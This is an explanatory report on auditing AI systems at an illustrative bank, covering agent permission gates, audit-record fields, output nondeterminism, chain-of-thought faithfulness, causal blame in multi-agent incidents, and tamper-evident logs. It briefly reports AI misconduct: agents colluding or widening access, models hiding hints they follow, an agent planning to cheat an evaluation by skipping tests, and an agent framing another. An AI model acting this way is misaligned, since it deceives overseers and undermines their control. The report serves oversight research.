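Jing's design relies most on fixed rules. The gate that applies them doesn't evaluate arguments, so another agent can't persuade it to make an exception. But the rules only protect against dangers that their writers foresaw. Kovrr notes that three agents with reasonable permissions can together do something that none of them was authorized to do. Similarly, a rule that caps each payment at $500 will allow twenty payments of $499. A gate that tracks earlier actions can limit the total, and *Trident*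 includes rules of this kind. It is harder to write a rule against piecing together a secret from several harmless documents, and Surapani and colleagues list limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems.

These replies are largely untested in combination. Jing left out collusion between agents, used a single computer and did not test whether an agent could persuade a person to grant wider access. Zhu and colleagues tried to test messages, approvals and actions in one experiment but discarded the results because some messages between agents were malformed. Tallam's prototype narrowed authority correctly in every trial, but Tallam has not yet tested it on a live agent benchmark. None of these studies measured how often agents with separate credentials would approve each other's harmful requests.

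## What a record must contain to trace an output to a decision

The bank's checks on releases, changes, queries and agent actions produce records. Months later, somebody may have to explain a single bad answer using only those records, so the bank should choose which fields to record based on what an investigator would ask.

### From questions to fields

| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
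| What did the user ask? | The whole input as the model received it, the time, and the identity of the person or program that sent it |
| What did the model answer? | The complete output, including any tool calls and anything a filter removed |
| Which configuration answered? | The configuration digest, the name of the deployment and any random seed |
| Who put that configuration there? | The proposer, the approver and the program that deployed it |
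| On what evidence? | Test reports, the stated reason, and any conditions or exceptions |
| Who acted on the answer? | The person or program, the action taken, and any edits made first |

The whole input includes the customer's question, the system prompt, earlier messages and any documents the retrieval program fetched. If the bank keeps only the question, an investigator can't see that an old leaflet supplied last year's rate.

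Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, derive a similar list from the possible causes of an incident. The cause may be a fault in the system, such as a badly written system prompt, something in its surroundings, such as a malicious email or a broken tool, or the agent's mishandling of the task, such as overlooking an instruction. A copy of the user's message mainly helps identify causes in the surroundings, while outputs, timestamps and identifiers help identify all three kinds.

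The evidence field is easy to neglect in approval records. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying which person reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. An approval recorded only as "reviewed by risk team" has the same gap.

The last question in the table is often the hardest, because people act on answers outside the system that logs them. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a hospital where an assistant drafts notes and follow-up plans, and the safety office later finds that patients with abnormal test results waited too long. To explain the delays, investigators need not only the drafts but also a record of how often doctors accepted them with hardly any edits. With an agent, they need the state of each tool before and after it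 acted. Ezell and colleagues note that snapshots of an agent's browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

### Decisions beside technical events

Ojewale and colleagues propose recording approvals and technical events in a single log that covers a model from the collection of its training data through adaptation and deployment to monitoring and incidents.

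The design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters run inside existing tools. Emitters in training tools report when a run starts or an evaluation finishes, and those in deployment tools report a new prompt or a larger share of traffic. People use a separate form to record three types of decision: approvals, waivers that permit a departure from the usual controls, and attestations, such as a statement that the bank has a licence for its data. For each decision, they enter the owner, reason, scope and supporting documents.

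The store layer keeps all these events in one append-only sequence. An auditor can use the third layer to check the log for alterations, filter it by model or deployment, compare two releases and export a set of records. The system can log the exports too, so others can see who inspected what.

Every event has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment of a high-risk system. A program could then search for deployments that lack that approval.

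Developers can add such a log with little code by using the accompanying Python library. It attaches to a common training tool and a common type of web server, and includes a command-line tool for entering approvals and a program that checks the log. Ojewale and colleagues describe the library as a proof of concept. They call its overhead modest but give no measurements, and they leave to future research how auditors would use such a log and whether it would change anyone's behaviour.

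The library also lacks parts the bank would need. Its entries contain hashes but no signatures, and the command-line tool asks for the approver's name, so someone else could type Ben's. The web component stores hashes of questions and answers, with an optional short preview. A hash can confirm that a customer's saved copy of an answer is genuine only if the copy matches exactly, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. The full design therefore points to more detailed logs with stricter access.

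### Four records and one wrong answer

Suppose the bank has opened its mortgage assistant to customers. The four invented records below include the prompt edit in which Ana deleted the line "Do not recommend a particular mortgage."

| Field | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Release approved | Prompt edit approved | Question answered | Complaint received |
| Date | 2 March | 18 May | 20 May | 3 August |
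| People | Hana approves for the risk committee | Ana proposes, Ben approves | A customer | Farid takes the complaint |
| Conversation | – | – | C-8841 | C-8841 |
| Configuration digest | 91d3… | 91d3… replaced by c8f7… | c8f7… | – |
| Content | Condition: the assistant must not recommend a particular mortgage | Deletes one line; reason given: "shorter answers" | "Which mortgage should I take?" The assistant recommends one that the customer can't afford | The customer applied, and underwriters found the mortgage unsuitable |
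| Evidence | Evaluation report E1 | Test run T5 | Two leaflets retrieved | The customer's letter |
| Earlier approval | – | R1 | – | – |

An investigator who starts with the complaint can follow it back in four steps:

1. R4 gives the conversation number, C-8841, which leads to R3.
2. R3 contains the question, the wrong answer and the digest c8f7….
3. A search for the approval that introduced c8f7… finds R2. Ben approved it, Ana proposed it, and the only line that changed was the one against recommending a mortgage.
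4. R2 refers to R1, in which Hana had approved the assistant on condition that it made no such recommendation.

The last step matters because R2 looks harmless by itself. Ben had authority to approve prompt edits, but this edit removed the line that enforced Hana's condition. Under Ojewale and colleagues' scheme, the bank should have had a waiver from someone entitled to relax that condition, so an investigator can now look for one.

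If R3 lacked the digest, the trace would break at the third step. The date can't replace it, because the bank introduces new configurations gradually. Suppose that on 20 May c8f7… handled 10% of conversations and 91d3… the other 90%. The wrong answer is some evidence of which configuration produced it. If the new prompt leads to a recommendation in one of every 20 such conversations and the old one in one of every 1,000, the chance that c8f7… gave this answer is

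(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001) = 85%.

That leaves a 15% chance that the old configuration produced the answer and Ben's approval had nothing to do with it. Storing the digest would have taken a few bytes and removed the doubt.

Other missing fields would stop the trace elsewhere. Without the conversation number in R4, Farid would have to search about 20,000 conversations for that day, provided the customer remembered the date. If R2 named a shared account, the trace would end with a group of engineers. If R2 didn't refer to R1, the investigator would still reach Ben but might never learn about Hana's condition.

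### Why the log must keep the answer

If the bank saves space by storing only the question and the configuration, it may not be able to reproduce the answer by asking the model again when someone complains, because most assistants choose each word partly at random. Fixing the random seed, or setting the temperature (which controls the randomness) to zero, reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it.

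Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a calculation can affect the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference that small can change which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. Servers process several users' requests together. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the size of that group can change the order of the arithmetic, so one customer's answer may depend on how many other people are using the service.

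*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that outputs varied between repeated runs even when the server handled one request at a time, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. It tested a standard feature that saves time by reusing earlier calculations when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. The tests covered 80 tasks in which an agent used tools over several turns. With the feature off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations.

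For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, reusing calculations saved from earlier requests produced a different run from recalculating them in 37.4% of tasks, and in 82.5% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits each. Restoring the same saved state made the runs repeatable again. The answer therefore depended on what the server had stored, which is not part of the request and which operators don't normally record.

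In a related test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but overall accuracy did not detectably change. The bank's average test score could therefore stay the same while a customer got a different answer.

Some documentation schemes already allow for this variation. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) presents a record card for researchers who use AI in their writing. The example card includes the temperature, a hash of the inputs, a statement of what the human authors checked and a warning that exact regeneration may vary. It identifies the model only as a member of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 family, which would be too vague for the bank because many sets of weights could fit that description.

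Re-running a model can help check a recorded answer, but it can't replace a missing one. The log has to keep the answer the customer saw, or at least its hash if the text is stored elsewhere, subject to the rules on personal data.

### The weight of a model's stated reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This text is also an output of the model and may leave out what determined the answer. If R3 included a chain of thought, it might therefore mislead an investigator about the reason for the recommendation.

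Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on two models from early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness scores from 39.7% to 89.9%, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general finding that models often fail to mention hints they follow.

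Asking the model to explain its output afterwards is no more reliable. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, its response described the school method of carrying the one.

Stated reasoning is still worth keeping because it can give investigators a lead. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests. They also cite evidence that penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour. A bad plan in the chain of thought is therefore a good reason to investigate, but its absence doesn't clear the model. In the bank's case, comparing the two prompts in R2 gives better evidence than anything the assistant wrote about its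 motives.

### Identifiers that cross company boundaries

The bank may have bought its assistant from a vendor that built it on another company's model. Suppose the model's developer calls it D-9, the vendor sells the assistant as Adviser 3.2, and the bank logs it as "mortgage-web". If each company records only its own name for the system, nobody can connect R3 to the developer's decision to release D-9.

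Each company therefore has to store its neighbour's identifier beside its own. When the bank sends a question to the vendor, it attaches the number C-8841. The vendor saves that number with its own request number and passes its own request number to the developer. The answer comes back with the identifier of each version used to produce it.

Some of those identifiers depend on the supplier's cooperation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes, for example, that OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes made while the model name stays the same. The bank can save this fingerprint in R3 but can't recompute it from the weights, whereas it could recompute a hash of its own files.

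Companies may also refuse to share their logs, which can contain trade secrets and other customers' data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company instead publish a signed pointer along with a few harmless details, such as a model version and its hash. The pointer gives the location of a log and the number of one event in it. An auditor can then confirm that the vendor and the developer are referring to the same model without reading the developer's log.

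A pointer is useful only while the record it points to exists. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. The customer in the example complained 75 days after the conversation. Under a 30-day limit, the developer would have deleted its copy about six weeks earlier, so the bank has to keep its own copy or arrange in advance for the developer to keep its copy longer.

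### From a trace to responsibility

The four records show that Ben approved the configuration that gave the wrong answer. They don't prove that deleting the line caused it, since the old prompt might have produced the same recommendation that day. Ojewale and colleagues say that an audit trail gives the order and structure of events "but not causal explanation". The bank could run the question through each configuration several hundred times. If c8f7… recommended a mortgage far more often than the other, the edit probably contributed.

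Even then, Ben may not be the right person to blame. He could not have guessed the effect from Ana's reason, "shorter answers". The people who wrote test run T5 may have forgotten to include a request for a recommendation, or Ben's manager may have given him 40 edits to approve that afternoon. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe liability without accountability as "punishment without proof", and disciplining Ben based on R2 alone would come close to that.

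Computer scientists have automated part of this judgement for ordinary programs. In *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), each computer in a network keeps a signed log of its messages. Any other computer can run that log through a reference copy of the program and compare the results. A mismatch proves that the first computer departed from the rules. The system guarantees that it will eventually trace any fault affecting a correct computer to the computer responsible, and that a correct computer can always disprove a false accusation.

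This method works only if the program always responds to the same messages in the same way. It also can't detect a false report about the outside world. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. On many servers, a language model can respond differently to the same messages, and no reference program can supply the one correct answer to a customer's question.

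### How Audita grades causes and finds fault

In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) adapted the PeerReview approach to groups of AI agents, robots and human supervisors. Every message carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages that prompted it. After an accident, the system follows these citations back from the harm and discards any command whose effect never reached the harm. It then re-runs the events with some messages changed to see whether the harm would still have happened.

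Each remaining cause gets a grade:

grade = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a smallest set of messages that would have prevented the harm if changed, and W is the set of other messages held fixed during the test. Vertical bars denote the number of messages in a set. If a message belongs to several such sets, it receives the highest of its grades.

Suppose two of the bank's agents each tell a third to pay a fake invoice, and either instruction would have been enough. Changing only one instruction doesn't stop the payment, so a method that tests one message at a time finds no cause. Changing both stops it, so X contains two messages, W is empty, and each sender gets a grade of 1/2. If the payment had needed both instructions, changing either would have stopped it, and each sender would get a grade of 1. The grades measure how much each message mattered and need not add up to one. The grading method can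 also cover an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt.

Audita distinguishes causing harm from being at fault. Borrowing from negligence law, it checks what duty each participant had, whether the participant breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. Its main guarantee is that it never finds a participant culpable if that participant's own signed messages complied with its registered duties.

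The guarantee covers a deliberate attempt to frame someone. A dishonest agent can follow the rule "if Farid's agent sends a message, cite it and issue a harmful command; otherwise behave". Farid's agent then becomes a cause of the harm, because the dishonest agent would not have issued the command without that message. Du and Chen staged 600 incidents using this attack and a related one. In every incident, the innocent agent received the maximum causal grade, but the system did not find that agent culpable and identified the attacker.

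These guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can re-run the whole system exactly, which requires fixed model weights, seeds and software, and one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. With a hosted model that varies, they get only a statistical estimate.
- The agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination elsewhere, the system missed some of the responsibility, though it still blamed nobody wrongly.
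- Nobody steals a signing key. A dishonest key holder is allowed for, as in the framing attack.

In one experiment, a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school mathematics problems with deliberately introduced faults. The researchers scored each method by how far its grades were from the correct ones, so a lower score is better.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| A language model that reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
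| Shapley values, which average each participant's contribution over many combinations | 0.223 |
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Shapley values did better than Audita when the agents used the smallest of the three models tested (0.041 against 0.111). On a separate set of simulated robot accidents, Audita made no errors. In 300 of those accidents nobody was to blame, but language-model judges named a culprit every time, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer.

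Audita's perfect score shows only that it correctly applies its own definition of responsibility, because the correct grades came from that same definition. The tests did not establish whether a court or an accident investigator would agree with the results. All the accidents were simulated. The time for an exact calculation roughly doubled with each extra message under suspicion, passing one minute at 14 messages.

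Most of the advantage also disappears without replay. On 184 existing logs that nobody could re-run, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language-model judges. The bank would have much the same problem if it had logged its agents' messages but not kept the old configurations.

The verdict also depends on how the duty is worded. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the facts of each case the same, the finding of fault changed in 69.8% of cases. Ben complied with his registered duty if it was to confirm that the tests had passed, but breached it if it was to compare each edit with the conditions in R1. The bank has to choose the wording before the complaint arrives and keep a record of the version in force on 18 May, because if it used a duty written in August, it would be judging Ben by a rule he never had.

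## How hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses reveal tampering

The bank's case against Ben rests on four records, and Carl administers the storage that holds them. If Carl changes the approver in R2 from Ben to Hana, the investigators will question the wrong person. The bank can't easily stop Carl from writing to disks he runs, but it can link the records so that somebody else will notice the change.

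### Chaining the four records

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the text of record number i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as 32 zero bytes. The bank's log gives four hashes:

- h(1) = H(h(0), R1)
- h(2) = H(h(1), R2)
- h(3) = H(h(2), R3)
- h(4) = H(h(3), R4)

The latest hash, known as the head of the chain, depends on every record and on their order.

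Suppose Carl edits R2 but leaves the stored hashes unchanged. An auditor then recomputes the chain from the beginning. The values below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Stored hash | Hash recomputed after Carl's edit | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3fa2… | 3fa2… | Yes |
| R2 | 8d17… | c460… | No |
| R3 | 51be… | 0e9b… | No |
| R4 | f703… | 72d8… | No |

R2 fails because its text has changed. R3 and R4 are unchanged, but they fail because their hashes depend on R2's. To find the edit, the auditor can check each record separately, using the stored hash of the record before it. Only R2 then fails.

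Carl can defeat this check by replacing the stored hashes with the recomputed ones, which leaves the log internally consistent. The hash function is public and needs no key, so he can do this in a fraction of a second. He could also delete R2 and recompute the hashes of the remaining records.

Someone outside Carl's control must hold an earlier hash to catch him. Suppose the bank sent the head of the chain to its outside auditor on 1 June, when the log ended at R3. The auditor has 51be…, but Carl's new chain has 0e9b… at R3. A copy of h(1) from March would not have exposed the change, because it covers only R1. The June copy would not reveal an edit to R4, because R4 was added later.

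The same weakness affects logs built for AI agents. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Python package that chains records of an agent's tool calls, data access and approvals. Anyone can check the chain without a key, but an operator can still delete a day's records and rebuild it. The remedy is a witness, an independent party that stores the number of records and the latest hash. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund it through a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this remedy. However, the need for an outside copy follows from how the chain's hashes are computed.

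In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records this way to prevent a customer and a timestamping service from conspiring to backdate a document. Each new certificate included details of the previous customer's request. To insert a document into last year's sequence, the service would have to alter certificates already held by other customers, who in effect acted as witnesses.

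### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check. To confirm that R3 is in the log, someone who holds only the latest hash must work through every record after R3. At 20,000 conversations a day, the mortgage assistant would produce a million records in 50 days.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. The definition below follows Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an internet specification also known as RFC 9162. It uses two kinds of hash:

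- leaf(r) = H(0, r), for a record r
- node(x, y) = H(1, x, y), for two hashes x and y

The leading 0 or 1 prevents somebody from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. For the bank's four records, the tree looks like this:

```
            T4
          /    \
         p      q
        / \    / \
       a   b  c   d
       |   |  |   |
      R1  R2 R3  R4
```

The leaves are a = leaf(R1), b = leaf(R2), c = leaf(R3) and d = leaf(R4). Their parents are p = node(a, b) and q = node(c, d). The root, T4 = node(p, q), commits the bank to all four records.

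An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is under a particular root. Suppose the customer has a copy of R3, and the bank's regulator has given her T4. The bank sends her two hashes, d and p, and she takes three steps:

1. She computes c = leaf(R3) from her copy.
2. She combines it with d to get q = node(c, d).
3. She computes node(p, q) and compares the result with T4.

If the two values match, her copy of R3 is in the log that T4 describes, and she has checked this without seeing the other three records. If the bank had altered R3 before computing T4, her copy would give a different c and the comparison would fail. The bank could not make the comparison succeed by inventing new values for d and p, because finding suitable ones is infeasible.

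An inclusion proof concerns only one root, so Carl could rewrite R2, compute a new root and still give the customer a valid proof for R3. A consistency proof prevents this by showing that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order.

On 1 June the log held three records and its root was T3 = node(p, c). In August, with R4 added, the root is T4 = node(p, node(c, d)). The bank sends the outside auditor p, c and d. The auditor uses p and c to rebuild T3, and all three to rebuild T4. If both match the published roots, nobody changed the first three records between the two dates.

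If Carl had edited R2, b would have changed, and so would p. The old p would still give T3 but not the new root, while the new p would give the new root but not T3, so he can't find one set of hashes that gives both roots.

### The cost of a proof

An inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree. For a million records, that is at most 20 hashes (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof can need one more hash, for a total of 672 bytes.

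With a chain, a proof for an early record could require nearly a million hashes. Even if the bank chained only the records' hashes and kept their text elsewhere, it would have to send up to 32 megabytes. Doubling the log doubles that figure but adds only one hash to the tree's inclusion proof.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared a hash chain with their tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the log might take 800 megabytes with the chain and took 3 kilobytes with the tree. They assumed that the operator who wrote and signed the log might be dishonest from the start, whereas earlier tree designs had mostly assumed an honest author. They therefore used consistency proofs to compare successive versions of the log.

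They also stressed that short proofs are useful only if people ask for them. If the operator knows that nobody will check a new event, it can alter it without being caught. In their design, whoever submits an event must therefore immediately pass the resulting root to auditors, at least one of whom must be honest.

### Forward-secure keys

Outside copies do not cover records written since the last copy. If the bank sends out a root every hour, an intruder who takes over the log server could alter up to an hour's conversations, or about 830.

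Forward-secure keys protect records during that gap. The server gives each record a tag, a keyed hash that nobody can compute without the secret key. After each record, it derives a new key and erases the old one:

- tag(i) = MAC(K(i), r(i))
- K(i+1) = F(K(i)), after which the server erases K(i)

MAC stands for message authentication code, the usual name for a keyed hash. F is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An auditor keeps K(1) on a separate machine and can derive every later key from it.

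If an intruder breaks in just after the server has tagged R3, the only key left is K(4), so the intruder can forge R4 and every later record but can't make valid tags for altered versions of R1, R2 or R3. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey combined a hash chain with changing keys in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998). Their system also encrypted the entries so that an intruder couldn't read the earlier ones.

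This protects the bank against an outsider who gains access late, but much less against Carl, who could have copied K(1) when he set up the server. Anyone who holds K(1) can forge tags, so the bank should give that key to somebody who does not administer the log, and a court would have to trust that person.

### Removing the newest records

Separate tags do not show whether records are missing from the end of the log. An intruder who can't alter R3 might delete it. R1 and R2 would still have valid tags, and the log would appear to end in mid-May.

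Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, address this in a system called Nitro. Its server combines the tags into one running value and overwrites the old value each time:

A(i) = A(i−1) ⊕ MAC(K(i), r(i))

The symbol ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit so that applying the same string twice cancels it out. To hide the deletion of R3, the intruder has to turn A(3) back into A(2). That requires the tag for R3, which the intruder can't compute because the server has erased K(3).

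KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stored its tags unencrypted beside the records, so an intruder could delete the newest records and present an older tag as the current one. Nitro also saves its running tag periodically, but encrypts it with a value the intruder can't recover. If the final check fails, the auditor can use these saved tags to find how much of the log is still intact.

Zhao and colleagues tried two attacks, each 20 times, with Nitro saving a tag for every record. One attack cut the log off at a random point, and the other was a tampering scenario from earlier research. Nitro detected every alteration and correctly identified the untouched records, but no software of this kind can stop an intruder with full control of the machine from wiping the disk.

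### Checkpoints and timestamps

A signed checkpoint is the most useful thing for the bank to send outside. It contains the log's name, the number of records, the root and the time, all signed by the bank. If a checkpoint gives the number of records as four, Carl can't later present a log with three. The bank also can't deny issuing a checkpoint it signed. The bank should issue checkpoints on a fixed schedule, even when there are no new records, so that a missing one gives an early warning.

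The bank's signature does not prove when a record was written, because Carl can set the server's clock. In August he might add a waiver dated 17 May that allowed Ana to remove the line from the prompt. To guard against this, an outside timestamp authority signs the root and the time it received the root, using its own clock. If the first timestamp covering the waiver is from August, the bank will have to explain the gap. The timestamp shows only that the waiver existed by then, so an honest record entered late would look the same as a backdated one.

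### Showing different logs to different readers

Carl could also keep two logs. In the one he shows the regulator, Hana approved the prompt edit, and in the one he shows the bank's auditors, Ben did. Each log has its own root, signature and timestamp, and each passes every inclusion and consistency proof. Cryptographers call this equivocation, or a split view.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can get round their checks in this way, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers can expose the operator by comparing the roots they have received, which is called gossip, but the specification does not define how to do this. If the regulator and the auditors compare their checkpoints for four records and find different roots, the two signatures are evidence against the bank.

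Witnesses make this comparison routinely. Before signing a new checkpoint, a witness requests a consistency proof linking it to the last checkpoint the witness signed. If the proof fails, the witness does not sign. Readers accept a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose readers require signatures from t of n witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints would need t signatures each, so at least 2t − n witnesses would have to sign both. If readers require two of three signatures, Carl needs one dishonest witness. If they require four of five, he needs three, but the bank can't issue an acceptable checkpoint when two witnesses are offline. As with the release approvers, three witnesses under one manager offer little more protection than one.

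A witness receives only hashes and counts, so it can help reveal tampering without reading customers' questions. But it can't tell whether an entry was false when it was written.

Du and Chen propose a recorder for accidents involving AI agents and robots. It divides the messages into fixed windows, signs a Merkle root for each, and links it to the hash of the previous window. Every party with a stake in the outcome, including the machine's maker, the insurer and the regulator, keeps a copy of each root. These parties are suitable holders because their interests conflict after an accident, so they would probably find it hard to agree on a false version of the record.

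### When a public blockchain helps

A public blockchain, such as Bitcoin's, is a hash chain that many computers maintain together under rules that make old entries very expensive to rewrite. The bank could put one 32-byte root a day into a Bitcoin transaction to cover that day's 20,000 conversations. It would have to pay a fee and wait for confirmation.

The transaction would serve as a timestamp and a public copy that neither the bank nor any single witness could withdraw. This is worth having if the parties can't agree on any witness, or if the evidence may have to outlast all the organisations involved. Two rival companies in countries that distrust each other's authorities might be in that position. The bank already has a regulator and an outside auditor who can hold its checkpoints, so a blockchain would add little.

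A blockchain by itself also doesn't prevent a split view. Carl could publish two roots each day and tell each reader about a different one. To detect this, the readers would have to agree in advance where the bank's roots must appear, and then look there for extra ones.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency is a working example of these methods. A website proves its identity with a certificate from a certification authority. If an authority wrongly gives a criminal a certificate for a bank's website, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Before public logs existed, such mistakes usually went unnoticed.

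Under this scheme, authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a stated time, and browsers can reject certificates that lack this promise. Monitors download the new entries and check the roots. If the bank finds a certificate it never requested, it can ask the authority to revoke it.

The logs do not prevent wrongful certificates, and they help only if website owners check them. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a wrongful certificate could be in use for up to twice the permitted delay before anyone can examine it. Their version 2.0 is an experimental specification that refines an earlier design. According to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log*, current logs use either the older interface, RFC 6962, or a newer one based on static files.

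The bank could borrow the idea of a signed promise by having the assistant give the customer a signed receipt with each answer. The receipt would commit the bank to adding the record to the log within an hour. If Carl later left R3 out, the customer could use the bank's signature as evidence that it should be there.

### SCITT and its current status

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, has extended the approach beyond certificates. Its SCITT project (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) covers signed statements about any product, with software as the first use. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out the design, which the bank could apply to a model release as follows:

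1. Hana signs a statement approving the files with a particular manifest hash. SCITT calls her the issuer.
2. A transparency service, which runs the log, checks her signature and applies its registration policy. The policy might accept release approvals only from members of the risk committee.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the statement is there.
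4. Before loading the weights, the serving system checks both the statement and the receipt. It doesn't need to contact the transparency service to do so.

The service has to log its own registration policies too, so an auditor can see whether someone loosened the rules shortly before a release. If an evaluation report is confidential, the issuer can sign its hash and keep the text private. An issuer can also register one statement with several services and collect a receipt from each.

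Birkholz and colleagues require that nobody can change or reorder the statements and that everyone with access sees the same sequence. They leave the data structure open, so a buyer has to ask how a particular service prevents split views. They also say that transparency holds dishonest issuers accountable but does not stop them.

The architecture became a Proposed Standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a companion document on how programs communicate with a transparency service was in the final editing queue in late November. On 17 December, the IETF's steering group was due to consider a receipt format for one type of log. A receipt format for another type was in its first draft.

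The same page lists 39 related drafts, roughly half of them about AI models or agents. They include formats for recording agents' actions, refusals and approvals, and one for timestamps anchored in Bitcoin. Individuals wrote these drafts, and the working group has not adopted them. An organisation can use SCITT for model approvals now, but there is no agreed SCITT format yet for an AI agent's log.

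### Speed and lost records

Cryptography would hardly slow down the bank's conversation log. The assistant handles one conversation every four seconds on average. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach logged 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 when they moved the signing elsewhere.

Operating-system logs have many more entries. If the bank's agent runs programs in a sandbox, investigators may want a record of every file it opens and every connection it makes. Nitro logs 68 types of requests that programs make to Linux, including these. It has to tag each record immediately, because an intruder who gains full control of the system can alter any record not yet tagged.

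Zhao and colleagues reported processing overhead and lost records, not records per second. In seven stress tests, Nitro did 10 to 25 times better on overhead than existing systems, and in tests of ordinary applications 2 to 10 times better. The stress tests also measured the share of records that each system dropped under the heaviest load:

| System | Tamper-evident | Records lost, lowest to highest test |
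|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 9.8% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

The third row shows that adding tags to a fast logger can ruin its performance. Nitro avoids this mainly by giving each processor core its own key and running tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another, and by moving tagged records out of memory less often. A variant, Nitro-R, saves more work by discarding near-duplicate events before tagging them, but Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for financial systems.

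Lost records matter to an investigator even if nobody has attacked the log. If the system drops a record before tagging it, the loss leaves no trace and every later check will pass. If the system drops a record after tagging it, the check will fail just as if someone had deleted it.

### The flipped bit in Yeti 2022

When a check fails, the cause can be hard to find. For example, on 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitoring service, Cert Spotter, checked the first 65,569,149 entries in Yeti 2022, a certificate log that the company DigiCert operated. The root it computed did not match the one DigiCert had signed.

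In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) explains how he traced the fault to entry 65,562,066. The hash of that certificate was not in the tree. He flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn and found that the tree contained one of the altered hashes. In hexadecimal, the correct hash starts with b7 and the one in the tree starts with b6.

DigiCert couldn't repair the log without either finding a certificate that produced the wrong hash, which is infeasible, or signing a second root for the same number of entries, which monitors would treat as evidence of tampering. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) announced that Chrome would retire the log from 21 July. Websites kept working because browsers already required each certificate to carry promises from several logs.

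The hash check alone could not show what had gone wrong or whether DigiCert was at fault, because Cert Spotter would have raised the same alarm if DigiCert had replaced a certificate to hide it. The one-bit difference suggested an accident, since a different certificate would have changed about half of the hash's 256 bits. But someone with access to the server could have flipped that bit deliberately to disable the log. Andrew Ayer told other log users that the most likely explanation was a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray. O'Brien found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

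Conversely, an attack can happen without causing a check to fail. In 2020, attackers exploited a flaw in Saltstack, a program for managing servers, and gained access to the private key of another DigiCert log, according to Böck (2020), *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised*. They could have used the key to put valid signatures on false promises to include certificates.

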